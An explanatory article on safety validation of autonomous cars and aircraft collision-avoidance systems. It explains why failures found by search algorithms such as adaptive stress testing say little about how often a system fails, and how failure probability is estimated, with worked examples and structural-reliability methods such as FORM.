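# Rare failures found by search: how likely they are and when they matter

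## What is a rare failure, and how does search find one?

Before a self-driving car or an aircraft collision-avoidance computer goes into service, engineers run it in simulation and look for failures, which are runs in which it violates a stated requirement. Mature systems seldom fail, so engineers often use a search algorithm that deliberately alters the simulated conditions until the system does. A rare failure is one with a low probability under the conditions the system will meet in operation. A search can find failures that would happen every week across a large fleet of vehicles as well as failures that would probably never happen in the fleet's lifetime, so finding a failure does not by itself show whether it is rare. The same difficulty arises in red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a language model misbehave.

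### The system, its environment and its failures

In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), Corso, Moss and colleagues describe a simulated test as a system that interacts with an environment over a series of time steps. The system observes the environment and acts, and the environment changes in response. Disturbances are the things in the environment that vary and affect the system. The Stanford AI Lab's examples are sensor noise, the weather, and the behaviour of other road users or aircraft. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the same division to ships.

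A run contains a sequence of disturbances, x, with one or more at each time step. Corso and colleagues hold the system and the rules of the simulated world fixed, so x alone determines what happens. The failure set, F, contains every sequence that leads to a violation of the requirement. A requirement for aircraft might forbid two of them from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment.

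The environment model is a probability distribution over these sequences. It assigns each x a likelihood, p(x), which is high for ordinary conditions and low for strange ones. Experts can write the model from what they know or fit it to recorded data. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, instead based theirs on a sensor specification when they tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Their disturbance was an error in the truck's estimate of a neighbouring vehicle's position. They modelled the error as normally distributed, with a spread that grows with distance, and treated this as the largest error the specification allows. A probability calculated from their model therefore describes a truck at the limit of the specification, and a truck with better sensors should do at least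 as well.

Failure probability depends on both the system and the environment model. Under random sampling, Warner and colleagues found that a simple textbook driving model collided in 40.1% of runs, while the commercial planner never collided.

### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues distinguish three things that a tester may want to know. Falsification looks for any failing sequence whatever:

find x such that x ∈ F

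The likelihood p(x) does not appear in this formula, so a bizarre failure is as good an answer as an ordinary one. Most-likely failure analysis brings the likelihood in and looks for the failing sequence that has the most of it:

x* = arg max p(x), subject to x ∈ F

Failure probability estimation measures the whole failure set:

P(fail) = E[1{x ∈ F}] = ∫ p(x) dx, taken over F

1{x ∈ F} equals 1 when a sequence fails and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over sequences drawn from the environment model. Falsification and most-likely failure analysis each return a run that an engineer can replay and study. Failure probability estimation returns a number between 0 and 1, and Corso and colleagues single it out as the task that matters for acceptance and certification.

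### A car with ten distance readings

An example simple enough to calculate exactly shows how the three answers differ. On each trip, a car takes ten readings of the distance to the vehicle ahead. Each reading has an error drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A positive error makes the gap look wider than it is. The car collides if the ten errors sum to more than 15.

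The sum of ten independent standard normal errors is also normal, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 10, so its standard deviation is √10, or about 3.162. The collision threshold of 15 is therefore 15 / √10 ≈ 4.743 standard deviations above the mean. A normal variable exceeds that point with a probability of about 1.05 × 10⁻⁶, so the car collides about once in 950,000 trips.

Ten errors of 1.6 each would be enough for falsification, because they sum to 16. The most-likely failure has all ten errors just above 1.5. Equal errors reach a given total with the smallest sum of squares, and the likelihood under this environment model falls as the sum of squares rises.

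Whether 1.05 in a million is small enough depends on exposure, meaning the number of occasions on which the failure could occur. If each of n trips has the same failure probability p, and the trips are independent, then

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

expected number of failures = np

The formula for the expected number holds even when the trips are not independent, as when many cars drive through the same fog. The formula for the chance of at least one failure needs independence. For the ten-reading car they give these values:

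| Trips | Expected collisions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.05 | 65% |
| 10,000,000 | 10.5 | 99.997% |

A private owner who makes a thousand trips a year can ignore this failure, but a company whose cars make ten million trips a year with the same software should expect it to cause ten or eleven collisions annually.

### Sampling and searching

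The direct way to look for failures is Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing sequences from the environment model, running each one and counting the collisions. The estimate is unbiased because each condition appears in the test as often as the model predicts for real operation, but for the same reason nearly all the runs are uneventful. If each run fails with probability p, the first failure takes 1/p runs on average, or about 950,000 simulated trips for the ten-reading car. A test of 2,000 trips would have about a 0.2% chance of including a collision.

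Finding a failure by sampling takes far more runs when the failure requires an improbable situation and then an improbable event within it. For a failure whose probability is the product of two small probabilities, δ and ε, *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) gives the expected number of samples as on the order of 1/(δε). If each probability is one in a thousand, finding one example takes about a million runs on average.

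Unlike random sampling, search uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. As Corso and colleagues explain, the tester defines a cost function that measures how safe each run was. A common choice is the miss distance, the closest that two vehicles came to each other. The algorithm then looks for disturbances that lower the cost, which it can do without any information about the system's inner workings. Suppose a search on the ten-reading car starts with all ten errors at zero and raises them all by 0.1 whenever the previous change brought the car closer to a collision. After sixteen such changes, every error is 1.6, the sum is 16, and the car collides. Random sampling would need close to a million runs to find such a collision.

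Warner and colleagues observed a gap of this kind on the commercial truck. In their scenario, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane while noise distorts the truck's estimate of its position. They ran 2,000 Monte Carlo simulations, which took more than 26 hours, and found no collisions. They then trained two search methods on the scenario and tested each on 300 new runs. Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to look for likely failures, produced a collision in 94.6% of its runs. The other method, which trains a generative model on the least safe runs found so far, produced a collision in 3.1%.

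Both percentages measure how often a trained search method succeeded in making the truck crash, so neither estimates how often it would crash without the search. Only the Monte Carlo runs provide evidence about that frequency, and they give just a rough upper limit. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, give a standard rule that after n random runs without a failure, the failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 2,000 runs, the limit is 0.15%. In the same scenario, the truck's collision rate is therefore 94.6% under one search method and at most about 0.15% under the environment model.

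In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft that carried a prototype of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, and 18 of the searches ended in a near mid-air collision. The 18% is the share of searches that found a near collision, not the probability of one, because in each encounter the algorithm tried 2,000 variations of what the pilots might do and kept the one that scored best. Estimating the probability takes a further step, such as importance sampling, which draws test cases from a distribution rich in failures and then reweights them to recover the true probability.

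### Three meanings of "rare"

People who call a failure rare may mean one exact run, a group of similar failures, or everything that can go wrong with the system. The probabilities of these three can be very different.

The search on the ten-reading car returned a run in which all ten errors were 1.6. An exact sequence of continuous values has a probability of zero, but if the log rounds each error to the nearest 0.1, the chance that a trip produces exactly this record is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰.

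A failure mode is a group of failures that come about in the same way. An engineer might group all collisions in which at least one reading was wrong by more than 4, reasoning that a single bad reading contributed heavily to each one. This mode has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁸, or one in nearly 19 million trips, compared with the 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ calculated earlier for all collisions.

The total probability of a collision is more than ten trillion times the probability of the exact run. Over 100 million trips, the company should expect about 105 collisions, of which about five would involve a reading wrong by more than 4. It should not expect to see the record of ten errors of 1.6 even once. Each collision would come from a slightly different combination of errors.

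Test reports easily mix these senses. Lee and colleagues give a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one of the near mid-air collisions they found. The figure is for one exact encounter, and it is a probability per unit of the disturbances, so its size depends on the units the simulation uses for speeds and turns. It is not a rate of collisions per flight. Lee and colleagues use it as a relative measure of how likely an encounter is. They also sorted the near collisions by hand into modes. In one mode, two aircraft cross in altitude during the seconds between the system's first instruction and the pilots' response. Warner and colleagues used a computer to group truck collisions produced by adaptive stress testing, and found three clusters.

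The boundaries of a failure mode are partly a choice. If the engineer had set the limit for a bad reading at 3 instead of 4, the mode would have included more of the collisions and its probability would have been higher, with no change in the car. It is therefore hard to assess a claim that a failure mode is rare without knowing the rule for which failures belong to it.

### What a counterexample proves

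A failing run found by search is a counterexample to the claim that the system always meets its requirement. Ray and Thakkar point out that it does not show how probable the failure set is under the environment model. They give the example of an airliner's terrain warning system. Automated testing finds a combination of altitude, descent rate and distance to the ground at which the warning sounds too late for the crew to recover. This proves that the fault exists, but a certification authority still needs to know how often that combination occurs across the fleet.

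The ten-reading car fails about once in 950,000 trips. A second car that collides whenever its ten errors sum to more than 5 would fail about once in 18. A search could return the same counterexample for both cars, ten errors of 1.6, with exactly the same likelihood, so an engineer who has only the counterexample cannot tell which car is being tested.

Knowing where failures can occur can put an upper limit on how often they happen. Ray and Thakkar describe a small monitoring program whose fault can appear only for inputs of 50 or above. Under their input distribution, such inputs make up about 0.57% of the total, so the fault can affect at most that share of uses. This limit comes from combining an analysis of the program's branches with the input distribution, and could not be derived from a single failing input such as 73.

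A search that finds no failure is no easier to interpret. Lee and colleagues found no near mid-air collision in 82 of their 100 two-aircraft encounters, and they could not tell whether none was reachable from those starting positions or the algorithm had missed one.

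## Why does search return improbable failures?

A falsification algorithm looks for the conditions that make a system least safe, and its measure of safety usually ignores how probable those conditions are. Large disturbances tend to bring a system closer to failure than small ones, so the search moves towards extreme conditions even when milder ones would cause the same failure. Adaptive stress testing counters this by adding likelihood to the objective. It tends to find more likely failures, but for a well-designed system even the most likely failure may be very improbable.

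### What a falsifier minimises

Miss distance is an adequate safety measure when the requirement only concerns how close two objects come. For more complicated requirements, engineers often use temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. Each run then has a robustness value, which is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. The size of the value is the margin by which the run satisfies or violates the requirement.

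Take the earlier aircraft requirement, with its limits of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If h(t) and v(t) are the two separations in feet at time t, the robustness of a run is

ρ = min over t of max(h(t) − 500, v(t) − 100)

The formula takes the larger of the two terms because one adequate separation is enough. It takes the lowest value over time because the requirement fails if both separations are inadequate at any moment. If the aircraft are 800 feet apart horizontally and 60 feet apart vertically at the worst moment, the larger term is 300 and the requirement holds. At 400 feet and 60 feet, the larger term is −40, and the aircraft have had a near mid-air collision.

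Lee and colleagues say existing falsification algorithms look for the failure with the lowest robustness. In the aircraft example, robustness reaches its minimum of −100 when the aircraft are at the same altitude and no more than 400 feet apart. A minimiser therefore searches beyond borderline failures for the worst violation it can produce, whether or not pilots would ever fly that way.

Lee and colleagues also point out that in many settings a search can almost always find some failure. For example, if an oncoming car swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment, no driving software could avoid the crash. A falsifier that returns this collision meets its objective, but the engineer learns very little about the software.

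### Extreme errors in the ten-reading car

For the car with ten readings, robustness is 15 minus the sum of the errors. Suppose the simulator lets each error range from −5 to 5. Robustness is then lowest, at −35, when all ten errors are 5.

Under the environment model, a run's density relative to an error-free run is exp(−½ × the sum of its squared errors). A run with ten errors of 5 has a relative density of e⁻¹²⁵, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵. The most-likely failure, with ten errors just above 1.5, has a relative density of e⁻¹¹·²⁵, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Both runs end in a collision, but the density of the most-likely failure is about 10⁴⁹ times higher.

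Different searches would return different collisions:

| Search | Errors in the collision it returns | Relative density |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the most-likely failure | ten just above 1.5 | e⁻¹¹·²⁵ |
| Raise all errors together, stop at the first collision | ten of 1.6 | e⁻¹²·⁸ |
| Raise one error to its limit, then the next, stop at the first collision | three of 5 and one just above 0 | e⁻³⁷·⁵ |
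| Draw each error uniformly from −5 to 5 until a collision occurs | mixed | typically around e⁻⁴⁹ |
| Minimise robustness | ten of 5 | e⁻¹²⁵ |

Raising all the errors together gives a fairly likely collision, but only because the search happens to start from zero, spread the errors evenly and stop early. When the search minimises robustness, its result depends on the simulator's limits. If the engineer had allowed errors of up to 10, this search would have returned ten errors of 10, with a relative density of e⁻⁵⁰⁰.

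A search that samples uniformly can easily make rare failures look common. About one in 20 trips drawn uniformly ends in a collision, compared with one in 950,000 under the environment model.

Some methods learn where to sample. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of disturbances, keeps those that came closest to failure, fits a new distribution to them and repeats. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared this method's output with failures found by Monte Carlo simulation and reported that the method tended to produce too many unlikely failures. In one scenario it sampled too few failures at the far left and far right and too many from a relatively rare group in the middle. Fitting one broad, bell-shaped distribution to failures on both sides would produce this pattern. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into examples resembling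 its training data, matched the true failures more closely, scoring 0.89 on a measure of the match compared with 0.64 for the cross-entropy method.

### Adding likelihood to the objective

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most-likely failure by treating the search as a Markov decision process. This is a model of step-by-step decisions in which an agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state that depends only on the current state and the action. Here the agent controls the environment, and its actions are the disturbances. Each run goes as follows:

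1. The simulator starts from a fixed state, such as the positions and speeds of two aircraft.
2. At each time step the agent chooses a disturbance, such as a turn by one of the pilots.
3. The system under test responds, and the simulator moves to the next state.
4. The agent receives a reward based on the likelihood of the disturbance.
5. The run ends when the system fails or time runs out, and the agent receives a final reward.

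In the version that Lee and colleagues give, the reward is

log p(x | s) at each step before the end

R_E if the run ends in a failure

−d if the run ends without one

Here p(x | s) is the likelihood of disturbance x in state s, R_E is a constant of zero or more, and d is the miss distance. Because a sum of logarithms equals the logarithm of a product, the failing run with the highest total reward is also the most likely failing run. For runs that do not fail, the algorithm uses the miss distance to compare how close they came to failure.

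The scale of the final reward matters. In the ten-reading car, let the miss distance be 15 minus the sum of the errors, and measure log-likelihood relative to the error-free run:

| Run | Log-likelihood | Total if R_E = 0 | Total if R_E = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0 | −15 | −15 |
| Ten errors of 1 (no collision) | −5 | −10 | −10 |
| Ten errors just above 1.5 | −11.25 | −11.25 | 988.75 |
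| Ten errors of 5 | −125 | −125 | 875 |

When R_E is zero, a run that misses the other vehicle by 5 scores best, so a perfect optimiser would never report a collision. Raising R_E to 1,000 makes every collision in the table score above every safe run, and the most likely collision scores highest. Lee and colleagues therefore require a large enough gap between the reward for failure and the penalty for a miss.

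### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning algorithms improve their choice of actions by trial and error, and adaptive stress testing can use several of them. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which stores the sequences of disturbances it has tried as a branching tree. From each state s in the tree it chooses the disturbance x with the highest value of

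Q(s, x) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, x))

Q(s, x) is the average total reward that followed x in earlier runs, N(s) is the number of visits to state s, N(s, x) is the number of times the algorithm has tried x there, and c is a constant. Good results raise the first term, and the second term is large for disturbances the algorithm has rarely tried. When a run leaves the known part of the tree, the algorithm adds a branch, finishes the run with random disturbances and updates the averages along the path.

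When disturbances are continuous, the algorithm could try a new value on every visit and never learn which ones work. It therefore adds a value only while the number already tried at a state is below kN(s)^α, where N(s) is the number of visits to that state. Lee and colleagues set k to 0.5 and α to 0.85, so the algorithm tries about 25 values in 100 visits to a state.

The ACAS X prototype was compiled software whose internal state was inaccessible, so the search algorithm could not save a state and return to it. Instead, the algorithm chose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator, and the simulator used each seed to draw a disturbance from the environment model. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the same run. Even the random parts of the search therefore follow the environment model, unlike the uniform draws in the ten-reading example.

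Deep reinforcement learning instead trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. After each batch of runs, the algorithm adjusts the network to make disturbances more probable if they were followed by higher rewards than expected. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied adaptive stress testing to a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crosswalk. Several later studies reused this scenario.

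### Near collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues drew the starting positions of their two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model based on radar records of the national airspace, choosing starts that were likely to lead to a near collision. The disturbances were the pilots' own intended turns, climbs and changes of speed. The simulated pilots followed the collision-avoidance system's instructions exactly, with a delay of five seconds for the first instruction and three seconds for later ones. The sensors had no noise.

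Tree search and Monte Carlo sampling ran on the same laptop for the same computing time, up to about 2,500 seconds. Tree search found near collisions in a growing share of the 100 encounters as its time increased, while Monte Carlo sampling found none at any time limit.

Many of the near collisions were still very improbable. In some, two aircraft flying level at different altitudes were about to pass when one suddenly accelerated towards the other. No instruction could have taken effect in time. Lee and colleagues think this is even rarer in reality than in their environment model, because the simulator left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots before the first instruction. Making the system intervene earlier would reduce this risk but would also produce more unnecessary alerts.

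The starting positions can also be improbable. The search holds the start fixed and counts only the likelihood of what happens afterwards, so it does not penalize an unlikely start. In one near collision, the aircraft began by heading away from each other while turning towards each other, and Lee and colleagues were unsure how they could have got into that position. Limited time can also keep the search from finding the most likely failure, because tree search approaches the best answer as the number of runs grows, and 2,000 runs per encounter do not guarantee reaching it.

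Likelihood was more useful for comparing failures. Lee and colleagues also searched 100 encounters between three aircraft and found near collisions in 25. One encounter, in which an aircraft was trapped between two others, had a probability density of 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶. In another, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and were told to fly at the same vertical rate, so they closed in horizontally without separating in altitude. That encounter had a density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, nearly six billion times higher. The ACAS X developers already knew of this fault, which arises when three aircraft use a coordination method designed for pairs, and were working on it.

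A variant called differential adaptive stress testing searches for situations where one system fails and another does not. It runs two simulators on the same seeds and rewards a failure in one and a safe outcome in the other. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was due to replace. They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best runs from each. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 ended in a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 near collisions that occurred only with TCAS.

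Counts of this kind depend on the search as well as the systems. However, ACAS X also did better in large sets of simulated encounters, where the probability of a near collision was 17% to 54% lower.

### Waypoints in a flight-management system

Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested software that turns a flight plan into a detailed path. The search chose up to 12 waypoints between San Francisco and Los Angeles, along with the wind at each one. A failure occurred when the length of a turn in the output differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its angle and radius. Each method ran the software 5,000 times:

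| Method | Failures | First failure at run |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling real routes from a navigation database | 0 | none |
| Monte Carlo sampling from the environment model | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | 61 |

Moss and colleagues report that the failures from adaptive stress testing had the highest average likelihood and those from the cross-entropy method had by far the lowest. The cross-entropy method's settings probably contributed to the low likelihood, because it started with waypoints about one nautical mile apart on average, whereas the environment model put them 50 nautical miles apart.

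Many of the 4,394 failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, which the environment model allows but makes unlikely. Some differed only in minor details, so the search did not find thousands of separate faults. None of the sampled real routes produced a failure, so flight plans drawn from the database may rarely contain the conditions that caused these failures.

The reward in this study added the log-likelihood to a severity score and multiplied the total by 100 whenever the software failed. A tenfold larger error in the turn could raise the severity score enough to offset a likelihood 10¹⁰⁰ times lower. A search with this reward can again favour extreme conditions, even though the reward includes likelihood.

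### When the likelihood reward leads away from failure

A mature system may fail only after a series of unlikely disturbances, but at each step the search agent gets the highest reward for choosing ordinary ones. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that the agent may then learn to choose only ordinary disturbances and never find a failure.

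The miss distance normally prevents this, but engineers do not always have a suitable measure. Without one, every safe run receives the same penalty at the end. Suppose that penalty is 1,000 for the car with ten readings. A run with no errors scores −1,000, and a run with ten errors of 1 scores −1,005 even though it has gone two thirds of the way to a collision. Until the algorithm finds a collision by chance, each improvement in its score moves it back towards runs with no errors.

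Koren and Kochenderfer responded with go-explore, an algorithm first developed for video games in which rewards are rare. It keeps a pool of points reached in earlier runs. For each new run it picks one, favoring points that it has seldom visited or that have led to good scores. It replays the recorded disturbances to get back to that point, then continues with uniformly random disturbances. It can therefore build up a long series of unlikely disturbances over many runs.

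They tested three solvers in the crosswalk scenario, with a car approaching at 25 miles per hour. The agent controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's readings of the pedestrian's position and speed.

| Scenario | Miss distance in the reward | Time steps | Deep reinforcement learning | Tree search | Go-explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | 50 | found failures | found failures | found failures |
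| Medium | no | 50 | none | found failures | found failures |
| Hard | no | 100 | none | none | found failures |

Go-explore was the most reliable method for finding a failure, but it did not find the most likely one when other methods also succeeded. In the easy scenario, deep reinforcement learning found the most likely collision of the three methods. In the medium scenario, tree search found a more likely collision than go-explore did. The absence of the miss distance is a plausible reason that deep reinforcement learning failed in the medium scenario, but the pedestrian also started two metres further away, which may have contributed.

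A second stage, the backwards algorithm, looks for a more likely version of a failure the search has already found. It trains a neural network starting from the last step of the failing run, then from the step before, and so on back to the start. It found a more likely version of every failure Koren and Kochenderfer applied it to. Part of the gain may come from the extra simulation, since this stage used batches ten times as large as those in the original searches.

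The reward in these tests penalised each disturbance by its Mahalanobis distance instead of using log-likelihood directly. This distance measures how far the disturbance lies from its expected value, relative to its normal variation. Under a normal distribution, log-likelihood falls with the square of the distance. If the distance enters the reward unsquared, as in the published formula, the search may favour a less likely failure over a more likely one. Ten disturbances at a distance of 1.5 and a single disturbance at a distance of 15 would receive the same total penalty, although their relative densities are e⁻¹¹·²⁵ and e⁻¹¹²·⁵.

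### Unavoidable and repeated collisions

Even a likely failure may be of little use to an engineer. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that adaptive stress testing often returned collisions the car could not have avoided, such as a pedestrian running into a stationary car. It also tended to find the same type of collision repeatedly. The researchers changed the reward to address each problem.

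The changed reward uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to deal with unavoidable collisions. This set of driving rules defines a safe distance and how to respond when a vehicle comes closer. With the test's settings, which assume no reaction delay, a car travelling at 11.1 metres per second needs about 9 metres to stop for a stationary pedestrian. If the gap is smaller and the pedestrian is also dangerously close sideways, the rules determine how each party must respond. The reward counts a collision as a failure only if the car broke the rules for more than a chosen share of the run.

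Corso, Du and colleagues then drew 1,000 sequences of disturbances from the search trained with each reward. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the new reward, the car had behaved improperly in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise caused the car to drive on when a pedestrian stepped out in front of it.

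For repeated collisions they added a bonus for failures that follow different paths from those already found. To compare two paths, they divided each into the same number of segments and averaged the distances between the centres of matching segments. They tested this with two cars and two pedestrians, and asked each search for 25 failures:

| Type of failure | Original reward | With the bonus for difference |
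|---|---|---|
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| The two cars come too close | 0 | 6 |

With the bonus, the search found two types of failure that the original search had missed, although pedestrians still caused most of the failures. Both changes have drawbacks. A search that rewards difference may return a less likely failure because it differs from earlier ones, and a search that ignores unavoidable collisions omits events that would still hurt people and count towards the failure probability.

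### Searching for the whole range of failures

Another way to avoid repeats is to sample from the failure distribution, which contains every failure in proportion to its likelihood. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, showed how to do this when the next state depends only on the current state and disturbance. If v(s) is the probability of failure from state s, and s′ is the state that follows disturbance x, the search should choose x with probability

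π(x | s) = p(x | s) v(s′) / v(s)

Suppose another driver has a 99% chance of continuing normally, after which the chance of a collision is 0.1%, and a 1% chance of swerving, after which it is 50%. The probability of a collision is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599. The formula makes the driver swerve in about 83% of runs and continue normally in the other 17%. These are the true shares of collisions that follow each action, so the search would return both kinds, while a search for the single most likely failure could return only one.

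Calculating v(s) is the difficult part. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer described each vehicle with 900 possible states, which gives 810,000 combinations for two vehicles and about 6 × 10¹⁴ for five. So they solved the problem for the test car and one other vehicle at a time, and trained a neural network to combine the answers. In scenarios with two and five vehicles, this method found more failures than the methods they compared it with.

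*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) uses a diffusion model to approximate the failure distribution. The model generates disturbances, the simulator measures the robustness of each run, and the next round of training uses the disturbances with the lowest robustness so far. The robustness threshold for selecting disturbances moves closer to failure each round, so the method can start without any failing runs.

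Work from 2026 also emphasizes variety. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) searches for a small set of scenarios that reveals failures of different severity under varied operating conditions. Its tests include driving, robot manipulation and a four-legged robot. *DreamTest* (2026), which tests agents trained by reinforcement learning, does not count exact replays of known failures as new. It separately counts distinct failure behaviours, so that many small variations on one failure are not mistaken for many discoveries.

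A search can aim for varied failures rather than likely ones, and it needs no environment model to do so. *ProbeLLM* (2026) applies Monte Carlo tree search to language models. Each point in its tree is a question with a verified answer, and the search moves towards questions that tend to lead to further failures and areas it has explored little. Neither criterion measures how often people ask such questions.

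## Does the likelihood of one example show how often a system fails?

The likelihood of one failing run usually doesn't show how often a system fails, because the failure probability is the total over all failing runs and so also depends on how many different ways there are to fail. Two systems can have the same most likely failure even though one fails thousands of times more often than the other. Structural engineers do estimate failure probability from a single most likely failure, but their method relies on the boundary between safe and failing conditions being nearly flat.

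### Every exact run is improbable

The exact record of any trip in the ten-reading car is improbable, whether or not the car collides, even with each error rounded to the nearest 0.1. The most probable record, in which all ten errors round to 0.0, has a probability of only about 1 × 10⁻¹⁴. On a typical trip, the squared errors sum to about 10, and the exact record has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷. A collision whose record has a probability of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ should not be dismissed for that reason, because uneventful trips with nearly as improbable records happen every day.

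Long sequences of discrete choices behave the same way. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and draws each one with a probability that depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of the whole text is the product of these probabilities. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove that in a long output the average of −log₂(probability) per token is almost always close to the average entropy of the distributions the tokens came from. Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a draw is. If the entropy averages 2 bits per token, a typical 200-token answer has a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻¹²¹. The chance of a harmful answer is the sum of the probabilities of every harmful text the model could write, and the probability of one such text is almost useless for estimating that sum.

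### Three cars with the same most-likely failure

We can treat the ten errors of a trip as the coordinates of a point in ten-dimensional space. An error-free trip is at the origin, and a trip's distance from the origin is the square root of the sum of its squared errors. A trip's likelihood depends only on this distance and falls as the distance grows. The car collides when its errors sum to more than 15, so the boundary between safe trips and collisions is flat. The point on the boundary nearest the origin has all ten errors equal to 1.5, at a distance of 4.743.

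Of two other cars, one collides only when all ten errors are between 1.5 and 1.6. The other collides whenever the squared errors sum to 22.5 or more, which puts the trip at least 4.743 from the origin in any direction. Ten errors of 1.5 are a most-likely failure for both of these cars, and the original car's most-likely failure is just beyond the same point.

| The car collides when | Shape of the failure set | Failure probability |
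|---|---|---|
| all ten errors are between 1.5 and 1.6 | small box | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| the errors sum to more than 15 | everything beyond a flat boundary | 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ |
| the squared errors sum to 22.5 or more | everything outside a sphere | 1.3% |

For the sphere, the sum of ten squared standard normal errors follows a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom, so

P(fail) = e⁻¹¹·²⁵ × (1 + 11.25 + 11.25²/2 + 11.25³/6 + 11.25⁴/24) ≈ 0.0128

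This car collides about once in 78 trips, or 12,000 times as often as the car with the flat boundary. No car whose most likely failure is at this distance can collide more often, because with the spherical boundary, every trip that is no more likely than that failure is already a collision. The most likely failure therefore gives an upper limit of 1.3% on the collision rate and no useful lower limit. The upper limit holds only if the search found the most likely failure rather than just a likely one.

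The sphere's high probability comes from its size. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces* (Gerasimov and Vořechovský, 2023) gives the probability density of a distance ρ as the density at any one point at that distance multiplied by the surface area of a sphere of radius ρ. In ten dimensions, the area grows with the ninth power of ρ, so points farther from the origin are individually less likely, but there are many more of them. The two effects balance at a distance of 3, and most trips are near that distance, not near zero.

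The gap between the two failure rates grows with the number of readings. At a distance of 4.743, the flat boundary gives a failure rate of about one in a million for any number of readings. The sphere gives about 13 in a million for two readings, 31% for 20 and more than 99.9% for 50.

### The first-order reliability method

Structural engineers have a standard way to turn the most-likely failure into a probability. They first convert the uncertain quantities, such as loads and material strengths, into independent standard normal variables. They then search for the design point, which is the point on the failure boundary nearest the origin, and call its distance β the reliability index. The first-order reliability method, or FORM, replaces the boundary with a flat one that touches it at the design point:

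P(fail) ≈ Φ(−β)

Φ(−β) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −β. The formula is exact for the ten-reading car, since Φ(−4.743) is 1.05 × 10⁻⁶. It gives the same answer for the car with the spherical boundary, where the true probability is about 12,000 times higher. One of Gerasimov and Vořechovský's test problems has a spherical boundary and a true failure probability of one in a million. In eight dimensions, that probability puts the boundary at a distance of about 6.53, and FORM would estimate a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

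According to *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025), the first-order reliability method (FORM) suits problems with few random variables and a boundary that is flat or moderately curved. It becomes less accurate when the boundary curves strongly near the design point or there are several design points. The second-order reliability method corrects for some of the curvature by fitting a quadratic surface instead of a flat one.

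An engineer can still estimate the failure probability when there are several design points, as long as they find them all. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) works through an example with a parabolic failure boundary and design points at distances of about 2.91 and 3.09. Using only the nearer point would give a failure probability of 1.8 × 10⁻³, while using both gives 2.82 × 10⁻³, close to the 3.02 × 10⁻³ estimated from 100 million Monte Carlo samples.

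Missing the nearest point can cause a much larger error. In an example from *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017), an algorithm that approaches failure in stages settled on a point at distance 5 when another part of the boundary was at distance 4. It estimated the failure probability at 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, about 1/110 of the true value of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. In *Is it time to adjust the sails?*, Breitung describes the usual precaution of restarting the search from several random points. He also warns that FORM and its second-order version become less efficient as the number of dimensions grows.

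Engineers still use FORM on large problems. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) uses it to find the design point, which is the most probable pattern of weak soil that would make a slope slide. Two independent solvers confirmed that the design points were within 2% of the failure boundary. This supports their location, but the probability also depends on how flat the boundary is around them, which the check did not test. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* similarly says that FORM may work well in many high-dimensional problems but cannot show how accurate its answer is.

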